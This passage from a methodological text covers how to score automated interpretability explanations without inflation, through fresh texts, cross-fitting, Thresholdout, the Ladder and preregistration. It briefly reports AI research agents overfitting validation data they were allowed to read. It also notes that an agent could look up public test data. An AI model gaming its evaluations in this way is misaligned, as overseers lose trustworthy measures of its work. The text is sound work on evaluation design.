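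### One frozen set, fresh texts or cross-fitting

A single frozen final set is the simplest design, but it works only once. If someone revises the explanation because of a disappointing score, the final set becomes a selection set.

For most language-model features, researchers can draw a new test set. The correct answers are the feature's own activations, so the new texts don't need the human labeling that makes test data expensive in most of machine learning. The researcher only has to run the studied model on more text, and one run records the activations of every feature in the SAE. The extra scoring also takes little computation. After 40 rounds on 200 texts each, scoring the winning explanation on 246 new texts increases the number of scored texts by 3%.

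Drawing fresh texts in every round can make choosing the winner less reliable, because a draft can win by getting an easy batch. Drafts scored on the same texts share most of their luck. With 200 texts per round, the earlier estimates for the best of 40 equally good drafts put inflation at 6.1 points with separate batches. The estimate falls to 1.9 points with one shared set, provided the drafts' luck is highly correlated and the loop hasn't used its feedback to fit that set.

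A reasonable compromise is to score both the new draft and the current best on each fresh batch. This doubles the scoring but keeps the comparison fair. Whichever scoring method the loop uses, the winner's recorded score still comes from a batch used to select it, so the winner needs to be scored on one more fresh batch at the end.

Testing rare features can require a lot of fresh text. If a feature is active in one excerpt in 10,000, finding 123 activating examples takes about 1.2 million excerpts. At 32 tokens each, that is 39 million tokens, nearly four times the amount Paulo and colleagues recorded. In the 10,000 Pile excerpts that van der Ben and colleagues used, 258 of their Pythia features were active at least once, but only 143 had ten activating excerpts. Dropping the others makes the evaluation easier to run but limits it to the more common features.

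Scoring can also be the main expense, especially when people do it. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people label every image in their dataset would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. For image models, suitable photographs may also run out. A concept that appears in one photograph in 1,000 has about ten examples in a set of 10,000. Generated pictures could add more, but they are a different kind of data.

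Cross-fitting makes better use of scarce data by using each part in different roles in turn. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) presents it as a remedy for the main drawback of ordinary splitting, which uses only part of the data for each task. In the version in *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), the analyst divides the data into $K$ parts, fits the supporting models on all but one part, applies them to the part left out, repeats this for every part and pools the results. If the models were applied to their own training data instead, their errors could look too small.

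For a feature with 40 activating texts, a fixed three-way split might leave ten for the final set. Five-fold cross-fitting would instead run the entire loop five times. Each run would divide 32 of the texts between evidence and selection, then score the explanation it selected on the other eight. All 40 texts then contribute to the final score, and the margin of error on recall falls from about 25 points to about 12. The inactive texts need to be rotated in the same way if they are also scarce.

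The five runs produce five explanations, so the average score doesn't belong to any one of them. The same would be true if a loop pooled its batches as Lock Before Reveal does. The average estimates how well the loop explains this feature when it has 32 activating texts. To publish one explanation, a researcher could run the loop a sixth time on all 40 texts and report the cross-fitted average beside it. The average is a fair guide to the sixth explanation's quality if the five earlier explanations are similar to it in meaning. Otherwise the average is not a reliable guide, and the differences are also a reason to distrust the sixth explanation.

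Six runs may take too much compute, and a rare feature may not have even 40 activating texts. The remaining option is to reuse a held-out set but limit the information the refinement loop gets from it, for example by adding noise to the results, as in differential privacy.

### Keeping an agent away from the final texts

A single-pass interpreter receives only its prompt, so a correct split is easy to enforce. An agent can look things up, and tools like those Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent could expose final texts. A search tool might cover the full store of activations, including those from the final texts. A scoring tool might return the texts the scorer got wrong. Notes saved while explaining one feature might quote a text from another feature's final set.

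Public web pages can also expose an agent to explanations and test data. Neuronpedia's page for one feature of Gemma-2-2B gives an explanation ("trees"), shows activations and names their source, 16,384 prompts from a public copy of the Pile. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled their main corpus from the same copy, so a final set drawn from it could overlap with texts an agent can read online. The texts used for scoring can be public too. Chen downloaded the explanations and 25 test excerpts each for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features through Neuronpedia's public interface. An agent with web access could do the same without intending to cheat, since looking up a feature is a sensible way to investigate it.

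Telling the agent not to look is weak protection. A better approach is to give it a store that contains only evidence documents, run the scorer in a separate process that returns only the agreed feedback, clear or inspect notes between features, and block or record web access. If fresh text is easy to get, the researcher can also wait until the explanation is frozen to choose the final documents and run the model on them, so that no tool or note can contain their activations before then. Documents published after the public feature page was made cannot overlap with it, though newer text may differ from the selection set in other ways.

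## Reusing one held-out set with limited or noisy feedback

A rare feature may have too few activating texts to supply fresh batches. A researcher can then let the loop query one held-out set many times through a program that restricts what each reply reveals. The held-out set becomes a selection set, but it may still behave almost like a final set if the replies reveal little enough. The program can, for example, add random noise to the replies, using theory from data privacy.

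### Differential privacy

Differential privacy lets people publish statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Here the database is the held-out set, and each text in it takes the place of a person.

Let $S$ be the held-out set, and let $S'$ be the same set with one text swapped for another. A program $A$ that uses some randomness is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible replies,

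$$P[A(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(S')\in O].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the replies don't depend on the texts. If it is 0.2, swapping a text multiplies the probability of any reply by at most 1.22. If it is 10, the factor can reach about 22,000, which gives no practical protection.

Adding noise to the scores keeps $\varepsilon$ small. On a set of $n$ texts, swapping one text changes a draft's accuracy by at most $1/n$. The program adds to this accuracy a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero and has a width set by a scale $\sigma$. This makes the score $1/(\sigma n)$-differentially private. With 10,000 texts and $\sigma=0.02$, the noise is typically one or two percentage points, while swapping one text changes the accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.005.

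Two further properties make this useful for a refinement loop. The $\varepsilon$ values of successive replies add up, even when later questions depend on earlier replies. Nothing the interpreter does with the replies can increase $\varepsilon$, so its final explanation is as private as the replies, provided it learns about the held-out texts only through them.

It follows that the explanation can't fit the held-out texts much better than new ones. Take one held-out text, say "Whatever happens, don't stop", and imagine rerunning the whole loop with a new text in its place. Every possible final explanation is almost as likely as before. So the loop's explanation must fail on the original text almost as often as it would if that text had never been in the set. Averaging over all the held-out texts gives

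$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error rate on new texts}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{error rate on held-out texts}].$$

If the true error rate averages 20% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the held-out error rate must average at least 16.4%, so expected score inflation is at most 3.6 points. In an earlier paper, Dwork and colleagues describe a bound on the average like this one as folklore among experts. Their contribution was to show that a large gap between the two error rates is also very unlikely in any single run.

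### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every reply would use up $\varepsilon$ quickly. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout so that most replies cost nothing. It needs a score on the evidence set, a score on the held-out set, a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. For an explanation loop, it works like this:

1. Draw Laplace noise $\gamma$ with scale $2\sigma$ and add it to $T$.
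2. When a draft arrives, stop answering if the budget is zero.
3. Otherwise, draw new noise $\eta$ with scale $4\sigma$ and calculate the gap between the draft's evidence score and its held-out score.
4. If the gap is no larger than $T+\gamma+\eta$, return the evidence score.
5. If the gap is larger, return the held-out score plus noise with scale $\sigma$, reduce the budget by one and draw a new $\gamma$.

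The interpreter could have calculated the evidence score in step 4 without any help. All it learns about the held-out set is that the two scores roughly agree, and the noise on the threshold hides the influence of any one text on that verdict. The program spends budget only in step 5. Each unit spent adds $1/(\sigma n)$ for the noisy comparison and the same again for the noisy score, so the total is

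$$\varepsilon = \frac{2B}{\sigma n}.$$

A loop can therefore submit a great many drafts, as long as few of them score very differently on the two sets.

### An experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. Each example had 10,000 random numbers, called attributes, and a random label of 1 or −1, so the attributes could not predict the label. The training and held-out sets each had 10,000 examples. A simulated analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label on both sets. It kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard deviation from zero, then chose the $k$ with the strongest training correlations. To predict a label, it added up the chosen attributes, flipping the sign of those with negative correlations, and took the sign of the total.

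No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. With 500 attributes, this classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set.

The arithmetic is much like that of the 500 random rules described earlier. About 504 of the 10,000 attributes should pass both checks by chance, so the analyst was using nearly all that passed. Their held-out correlations average only about 0.015, but adding 500 of them moves the total 0.34 standard deviations in the right direction, which is enough for 63%.

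In the second version, the analyst could use the held-out set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04. Two chance correlations on sets of this size typically differ by about 0.014, so Thresholdout would have returned the training correlation for nearly every query. The analyst learned almost nothing about the held-out set, and so could not fit it. By the same arithmetic, the resulting classifier should score about 70% on the training set, but its held-out accuracy stayed close to 50%. That gap exceeded the threshold, so Thresholdout reported the poor held-out score.

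The researchers also tested data in which 20 attributes were related to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection had not blocked real discoveries. The researchers used normally distributed noise and smaller settings than their proof requires, so the experiment shows that the method can work well under conditions the proof doesn't cover.

### Five rounds on the "stop" feature

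In an explanation loop, the clauses of an explanation correspond to the attributes. The theory applies to detection accuracy if half of the held-out texts are activating, because balanced accuracy is then a simple average over texts, each scored as right or wrong. If the groups are unequal, the size of the smaller one determines how much noise the program must add. For example, with 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts, one non-activating text can change the balanced accuracy by 0.025.

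Here are five invented rounds with 10,000 held-out texts, $T=0.04$, $\sigma=0.02$ and a budget of 20.

| Draft | Evidence score | Held-out score | Gap | Threshold after noise | Reply | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'stop'" | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 20 |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'" | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 19 |
| "'Stop' after a negated verb" | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 19 |
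| The same, "or waiting at traffic lights" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 19 |
| The same again, "except in recipes" | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 18 |

The fifth round works as intended, since the interpreter gets a low score for the recipe exception, which fits only the evidence set. But the second draft uses up budget on a harmless gap, and the fourth gets an inflated score of 0.95 with a useless clause.

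Such mistakes would be common with these settings. The noise on the threshold has a standard deviation of about 13 points, more than three times the threshold. A draft whose two scores agreed perfectly would still have a 34% chance of using some of the budget in the first round.

A loop that kept the draft with the highest reply would choose the fourth draft. Once the loop has ended, the researcher can calculate and report that draft's exact held-out score, 0.90. The privacy guarantee covers this score because the held-out texts influenced the explanation only through protected replies. The researcher shouldn't report 0.95, which is a score on texts the interpreter has read.

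### What the guarantee is worth

With a budget of $B=20$, a noise scale of $\sigma=0.02$ and 10,000 texts, $\varepsilon$ is $40/200=0.2$. With 200 texts, the number Paulo and colleagues used for each feature, it is 10. Getting back to 0.2 with 200 texts would require either raising the noise scale to 100 points, or cutting the budget to one and raising the noise scale to 5 points.

Dwork and colleagues prove that if the replies are $\varepsilon$-differentially private, the held-out accuracy of the chosen explanation exceeds its true accuracy by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $3e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. For 10,000 texts, inflation will almost certainly stay below 20 points. This is a very weak guarantee, since the earlier estimate of inflation for the best of 40 equally good explanations on 10,000 texts was 0.9 points without any protection. Lowering the limit to 5 points with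 the same budget and noise would take 40,000 texts.

Guaranteeing the accuracy of the replies as well as the final held-out score requires far more texts, because the noise must then be tiny. For 40 rounds, a budget of 20 and replies within 5 points of the truth, the main theorem requires about 99 million texts, though the paper describes the values in its proof as "not intended for direct application".

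*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) derives tighter bounds by limiting the mutual information between the replies and the held-out set. For Thresholdout, this information is at most $B/(\sigma^2 n)$, which is 5 nats in the 10,000-text example. One step of the proof then limits the root-mean-square difference between the held-out score and the true score to 1.8 points. By a standard inequality, the difference is at most about 8 points with 95% probability, compared with the earlier limit of 20. For 200 texts, the root-mean-square limit is 80 points, which is still too large to be useful. The new bounds don't make the replies useful either, because the noise on the threshold is too large.

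Even with the improved theory, it is hard to guarantee more accurate scores by reusing texts than by the much simpler method of using new texts for each score. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 texts and wants a 95% probability that 40 scores are all accurate. Splitting the texts into 40 sets of 250 guarantees that every score is accurate to within 12 points. If the researcher instead reuses all 10,000 texts and adds normal noise to each score, the best bound that Rogers and colleagues give is about 15 points. Reuse also requires 40 times as many predictions, since each draft is scored on all 10,000 texts instead of 250.

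Part of the problem is that the proofs must cover an analyst who is trying to overfit. A search for the most damaging question strategy against Thresholdout, using 5,000 examples, produced errors far below the paper's own bound. In another experiment, with more than 5,000 examples, Thresholdout answered 40,000 questions without an error above 10 points.

Their method, Guess and Check, takes advantage of this. It uses one part of the data to guess each score and its margin of error, and a separate held-out part to check the guess. If the check passes, the analyst learns only that it passed. If it fails, the analyst gets a rounded held-out score, and later checks become stricter. On their test questions, this method beat simple splitting from about 2,000 examples upwards, which is still ten times the usual number of texts per feature. In a run with 30,000 examples, only four of 40,000 checks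 failed, and the guaranteed margin was nearly always less than twice the actual error.

### Why correlations are harder to protect

All of this assumes that each text has a small, known influence on the score, which isn't true of the pooled correlation used to compute simulation scores.

Suppose a feature is active on two of 10,000 tokens. The scorer correctly predicts activity on one, misses the other and raises one false alarm elsewhere, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Replacing the text that contains the correct prediction with one where the feature is inactive and the scorer predicts no activity lowers the correlation to about zero. The drop would be just as large with a million tokens, because a rare feature's correlation depends almost entirely on the few tokens where the feature is active or the scorer predicts that it is. Noise large enough to hide the effect of one text would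 therefore make the score uninformative.

The basic theorem also doesn't cover scores computed as an area under a curve, like those of van der Ben and colleagues, because these scores average over pairs of texts. Rogers and colleagues mention a version of Thresholdout for such scores, but say that its bounds need "unrealistically large" datasets.

One way around the problem is to give each text its own bounded score, such as a squared prediction error capped at 1, and average the scores. Another is to give only yes-or-no answers. SparseValidate, a second method from Dwork and colleagues, answers questions about the held-out set such as "is the correlation below 0.7?" and stops after a fixed number of questions or a fixed number of yes answers. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of replies, as in the description-length bound, so it holds however strongly one text affects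 the correlation. The researcher still has to know how often a fixed explanation would get a misleading answer by chance, which isn't easy to calculate for a correlation.

### Revealing only clear improvements

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a method for competition leaderboards that needs no noise. The program stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, the program releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

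With a step of 0.05, the five held-out scores in the table above would produce the replies 0.80, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. These replies would show the interpreter that the negated-verb draft was a real improvement and that the two extra clauses gained nothing. The best score can rise by 0.05 at most 20 times, however long the loop runs, so most replies repeat the previous score.

The guarantee covers the best score shown on the leaderboard, and the error it allows grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The constants again make the bound loose. For 40 submissions, 10,000 texts and a step of 0.05, it allows an error of up to about 15 points, 5 of which come from the step.

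Choosing the step in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from the data. A submission must beat the old best by more than $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the text-by-text differences between the two. If two explanations disagree on 10% of 200 texts, the threshold is about 2.2 points, so the new one needs a net gain of at least five texts. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic because it doesn't account for repeated testing.

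To test this version, they submitted random guesses for 4,000 hidden labels and combined the ones that had scored well by chance. A leaderboard that reported scores to five decimal places became badly misleading, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. Rounding scores to steps of about 1.6 points still left more bias than the Ladder did. In a second test, they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder changed only a few neighbouring places among the top ten. The competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so this test shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

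### One bit at a time

The program can limit feedback further by revealing only whether a draft beat the best one so far. The evidence suggests that this still gives the interpreter enough information.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave this one-bit feedback to research agents based on Claude Opus. The agents wrote and trained machine learning models for eight tasks, from image classification to language modelling. Their results matched or exceeded those of agents that saw full scores. The agents had plenty of training data, as an interpreter does if its evidence set is large. The lack of full scores might hurt an interpreter more if it has only a handful of evidence texts.

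The guarantee is also much better than Thresholdout's. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues can estimate the first model's accuracy to within 2.4 percentage points and the seventh's to within 4.7, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are within their margins.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that a candidate must pass before it replaces the current system. The method, REUSE, counts the test cases that only the candidate gets right and those that only the current system gets right. If the candidate were no better, it would have at most a 50% chance of winning each of these cases. REUSE accepts the candidate only if its lead would be extremely unlikely under that assumption. The standard becomes stricter with each round and each acceptance, to account for every sequence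 of decisions the search could have received.

If a loop tests one draft per round and allows a 5% overall risk of a false acceptance, with half of that risk assigned to this test, the first revision must correct errors on at least eight texts without introducing any new ones. In round 20, after two acceptances, a revision must correct at least 26. On 200 texts, that is a gain of 13 percentage points, which few late revisions could achieve.

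In one experiment, a classifier for forest data went through 200 rounds of automatic improvement, with up to eight candidates per round and the same 2,000 test cases reused throughout. The experiment was repeated 30 times, and every accepted change was checked on 50,000 other examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True improvement | Inflation of the final gain |
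|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it beats the current system | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| 5% risk divided equally over all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

REUSE makes each acceptance more trustworthy. But the unprotected search ended with an equally good classifier, and its final gain was inflated by less than half a point after as many as 1,600 candidates. Dividing the risk equally also prevented false acceptances, even though that rule ignores adaptive reuse. The experiment therefore supports strict acceptance tests in general, but gives little evidence that the extra allowance for adaptive reuse was needed here. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) gives a similar guarantee that counts only accepted changes, because rejected ones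 leave the system unchanged.

Some developers restrict feedback without using any of this theory. In the agent system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a controlling program uses only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases and never shares details of the failures. On the largest test suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The authors regard the close match as evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is a net of only two cases, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. Their other held-out sets have only four to eight cases, which they acknowledge can detect little beyond gross failure.

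No published system for automated interpretability appears to use Thresholdout, the Ladder or a feedback budget. Work that combines explanations with differential privacy has a different purpose. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020), for example, adds noise so that explanations of a model's decisions don't leak private data. The evidence that limited feedback would help an explanation loop therefore comes entirely from other kinds of search.

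### Compared with fresh texts

The table applies the earlier description-length formula to a loop that scores 40 drafts. It gives the 95% limit on how far the winning draft's held-out accuracy could exceed its true accuracy.

| What the loop learns from the held-out set | 200 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Every score, to two decimal places | 68 points | 9.7 points |
| Every score, rounded to the nearest 10 points | 50 points | 7.0 points |
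| Whether each draft beats the best so far | 28 points | 3.9 points |
| The same, stopping at the seventh improvement | 21 points | 3.0 points |
| Thresholdout, with $B=20$ and $\sigma=0.02$ | No useful limit | 8 points, by the tighter bound |
| Full scores from 2.5% fewer texts, then one score on fresh texts | 8.7 points | 1.2 points |

The method in the last row requires the same amount of scoring as the others. The researcher scores the 40 drafts on 195 texts instead of 200, which leaves enough scoring to test the winner on 200 fresh texts. That final score has no inflation, and the limit of 8.7 points allows only for ordinary sampling error. This method beats every form of restricted feedback at both sizes.

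Rounding the score helps little. A score rounded to the nearest 10 points still has 11 possible values, so 40 rounds of feedback can carry about 138 bits of information. One-bit replies work much better because they carry at most 40 bits over the same number of rounds.

Reuse also saves little work, because the scorer must make new predictions for every draft whether or not the texts are fresh.

If there are no fresh texts, the researcher can divide the ones available. Using 100 texts for selection and 100 for a single final score gives a limit of 12 points, compared with 21 for the best one-bit method on all 200. But the loop then has fewer texts for selection and may pick a worse explanation.

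Restricted feedback makes more sense when a researcher needs many trustworthy answers from one large set, perhaps to compare versions of an interpreter over several months. It can also be a useful precaution in a loop that will get a fresh final score anyway, since one-bit replies hinder the research agents little. Reuse would help most with a rare feature that has only 40 activating texts, but the guarantees are nearly useless at that size.

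### How the protection fails

The held-out texts must influence the explanation only through the restricted replies. An interpreter that can read the texts, or a list of the ones it got wrong, can fit its explanation to them directly, however carefully the program limits the scores it returns. Bertran and colleagues let agents access the validation data and told them to maximise their score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents hadn't seen. In their other experiments, the program kept the validation files out of the agents' workspace.

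A researcher who sees the exact held-out score, rewrites the interpreter's prompt and starts again also passes feedback to the new run without counting it against the budget. Restarting with a full budget has a similar effect, because all runs that use the same held-out texts must share one budget. Several loops that share their findings create the same problem as a contestant with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

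The calculations also assume that the texts are independent. If 10,000 excerpts come from 1,000 documents, ten from each, replacing one document can change ten results. The document is the proper unit, so $n$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ in the earlier example rises from 0.2 to 2. Similarly, if the scorer reads five texts in one prompt, changing one could alter its answers for the other four.

Behera and Payal (2026) point out in *Post-Audit Mirage* that reusable held-out sets deal with repeated use of a sample but can't supply information the sample lacks. If "stop" never follows a negated verb in the held-out texts, adding noise to the feedback or limiting it won't show whether the explanation is right about that case.

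## Fixing the explanation and the test before seeing the result

Fresh texts give an uninflated score only if the researcher reports whatever score comes out. Suppose someone scores a fixed explanation on five fresh sets of 200 texts and publishes the best result. If the true accuracy is 80%, the published score will be about 3.3 points too high on average. Trying several scorers or measures and reporting the best result, or choosing which texts to leave out after seeing the score, has a similar effect.

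The usual remedy is preregistration. Researchers write down their hypothesis, the data they will collect and the analysis they will run, and file a timestamped copy in a public registry before collecting any data. This has long been required for clinical trials, and psychology adopted it more recently, as it became clear that many published findings didn't hold up. In a large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if registration reduces selective reporting.

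### A registration for one feature

A refinement loop can test hundreds of explanations an hour, so its registrations should be precise enough for a program to carry out. Here is an invented example for the "stop" feature.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "'Stop' after a negated verb", word for word, with the model, SAE and feature number |
| Search history | 40 drafts; the winner scored 0.94 on 200 selection texts |
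| Final texts | 100 activating excerpts from the whole activation range, 50 random inactive ones and 50 inactive ones containing "stop"; all from documents published after registration, one excerpt per document, drawn with a stated random seed |
| Scorer | Exact model version, full prompt and settings; one text per prompt |
| Measure | Balanced accuracy, with error rates for the two inactive groups reported separately |
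| Pass mark | At least 170 of 200 answers correct |
| Stopping rule | Score all 200 texts once and then stop |
| Exclusions | None; repeat an unreadable answer once, then count it as wrong |

If the true balanced accuracy is 80% or lower, the explanation has at most about a 4% chance of passing. If it is 90%, the chance is over 99%.

The timestamp should come from a registry or another outside service, because people can change the dates on their own files. A controlling program can draw the final texts once the record exists. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar rule for automated research, requiring an AI system to register its hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before running any simulation or laboratory test.

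A fast loop could also register 200 poor explanations, of which about eight would pass by luck on average. Readers need to know about the failed tests too, so the registry should make every registration public.

Testing on new documents protects against texts that happened to favor an explanation, but a researcher has access to the scorer throughout and can tune the explanation's wording to suit it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to run the analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks in which any apparent effect was false. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other.

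On the second task, about 24% of all valid results crossed the threshold for a false effect, so a randomly chosen result would fail to cross it 76% of the time. The observed failure rate of 73% is no higher than this baseline, which suggests that most of these effects were due to chance and that any new test would have revealed this. On the first task, false effects carried over about twice as often as the baseline predicts, so some prompts had a lasting influence. Registering a future scorer would therefore be a sensible extra check on a refined explanation, and the median wait in the study was only about ten days.

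### One explanation or the whole loop

The registration above supports a claim about one explanation. To claim that a loop writes better explanations than a single pass, a researcher has to register the loop itself. The explanations don't exist yet, so the record specifies how they will be produced: the interpreter, its prompts and tools, the number of rounds, and the rule for picking a winner. It also specifies how to sample the features and which method to compare against. The program then freezes each winning explanation before drawing the texts for its final test.

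Features on which the loop crashes must stay in the results under a rule set in advance. Otherwise, a loop could raise its average score by crashing on hard features. The plan can still allow for surprises if researchers specify their response beforehand. For example, they might plan to extend the text search once if a feature has fewer than 100 activating excerpts.

A revision loop can raise the average score while making some explanations worse. If it improves 80 explanations by five points and worsens 20 by ten, the average still rises by two points. Anyone who wants to rely on a particular explanation therefore needs a test of that explanation.

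### The proposal for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro's proposal is for experiments that use language models as subjects, for example to see whether the models share human biases. Researchers using her template state the exact model versions, the verbatim prompts and their rules for handling refusals, and they clearly separate planned from exploratory analyses. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

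To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models with different prompts, questions and other choices to make 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have picked versions showing strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

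Vaccaro argues that registration is still useful when anyone can rerun an experiment in seconds for a dollar, because the low cost makes a hidden search easier and rerunning published code repeats only the version the researcher chose to publish. The objection that reruns make registration pointless is partly right for explanations, since anyone with the explanation, the scorer and the studied model can draw new texts and measure the inflation directly. But a rerun won't show that the researcher tried four scorers and published the most favourable one.

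A researcher could also search in secret and register only the best-scoring explanation. Vaccaro would require a history of earlier trials, but a dishonest researcher could falsify it at some risk of getting caught. Secret searching is a serious problem when the search and the registered test use the same data, as in the false-positive experiment where models chose among ten analyses of one dataset. It matters much less when the final test uses new texts, because no earlier search could have fitted the explanation to them. The remaining danger is that the search found a wording that exploits the scorer.

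Vaccaro points out that registration still lets researchers explore freely and report what they find, provided they label it as exploratory. This addresses others' worry that registration would discourage unexpected discoveries. In a refinement loop, everything before the freeze is already exploration.

The hardest objection to answer is that any single registered analysis is arbitrary. Her solution is to register a range of analyses and a rule for combining them, then report every analysis.

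### Thousands of versions of one analysis

Interpretability has already had disputes that depended on such choices. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found both partly right. The paper calls for audits to check, among other things, whether researchers registered their hypotheses in advance or formed them after seeing the results.

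*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) registered a range of analyses of this kind. It studied circuits, sets of connections inside a model that supposedly produce a behaviour. In this case, the behaviour was GPT-2 small completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Every option came from published software. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how large it was.

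Before the main run, Mahale committed the plan to a public code repository, with numerical thresholds and two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome. A separate append-only file recorded each departure from the plan and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result.

The plan covered 18,480 analyses. One search method crashed every time, and Mahale excluded it rather than repair it, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 found a circuit. Mahale's main measure was the flip rate, which is how often two analyses picked at random disagree:

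$$F = 1-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ the number that produced statement $c$.

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same measure of the circuit's effect | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, comparing only the main layers | 27.1% |
| Registered threshold for calling the statements unstable | 20% |

The two most common statements contradicted each other, with 41% of the analyses attributing the behaviour mainly to early layers and 28% mainly to late layers. Registering a single analysis would have prevented Mahale from choosing between them after seeing the results, but it wouldn't have shown which was right.

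The study also shows that a registered measure can mislead. Overall, the discovered circuits gave less stable statements than random sets of connections of the same sizes. But large random sets touch every component and so always produce the same statement. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% versus 42.3% for the random sets. Mahale reported both results, as registration should encourage.

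These rates come from one model and one task, and they concern circuits rather than descriptions of features. The choice of how to measure a circuit's effect also influenced which analyses remained. One option lost 78% of its analyses because they produced no circuit, while another lost almost none.

*HiPACE* (2026), a study of SAE features, shows what to do when a registered measure fails. The result was the opposite of the prediction, which the researchers traced to differences in the sizes of the feature groups. They developed a new measure on one part of the data, froze it before scoring the rest, and reported the original failure in the paper. Chen similarly listed which tests for scoring shortcuts were registered and which came later.

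### Trying to break the explanation

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, put less weight on fixing one analysis and more on trying to refute the claim. They gave two AI agents the same American health survey and told them to use only defensible methods. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and it did (p = 0.0006). The other had to find no association, and it got p = 0.855. Because the researchers asked for these results, the experiment shows that agents can produce opposite findings, but not how often they do so unprompted.

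Fa and Culjak argue that if agents can generate supporting analyses with almost no effort, they can generate attempted refutations just as easily. A published claim should therefore come with the best attempt to prove it wrong. For the "stop" feature, a critic might try "I wouldn't stop there", "never stop" and "not a bus stop". Ma and colleagues' close negatives serve the same purpose.

Searching for texts where an explanation fails catches some errors that a registered test on ordinary text would miss. But a critic has as much freedom to search as the interpreter, and most explanations fail somewhere. Ten failures mean little unless we know whether the critic tried 20 texts or 20,000. Even then, we can't use them to estimate how often the explanation fails on ordinary text, because the critic looked for difficult cases.

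The two approaches work best together. The critic can attack drafts during refinement, when its findings can still improve them. The registration can then specify a fixed number of attacks on the frozen explanation, with their results reported separately from the main score.

Weighting can also combine the two kinds of text in one estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), which tests claims about a model's internal mechanisms, draws some tests from the registered distribution and the rest from places where failures seem likely. The weights correct for the oversampling, as in the earlier example with rare activating texts. In one case, sampling this way raised the number of tests needed to confirm a high score from 64 to 131, so it is more useful for finding failures than for confirming success.

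### Looking before the sample is complete

The example registration forbids any look at the results before all 200 texts are in. This rule matters with an ordinary test. If researchers check a conventional 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%, or about 19% with ten checks.

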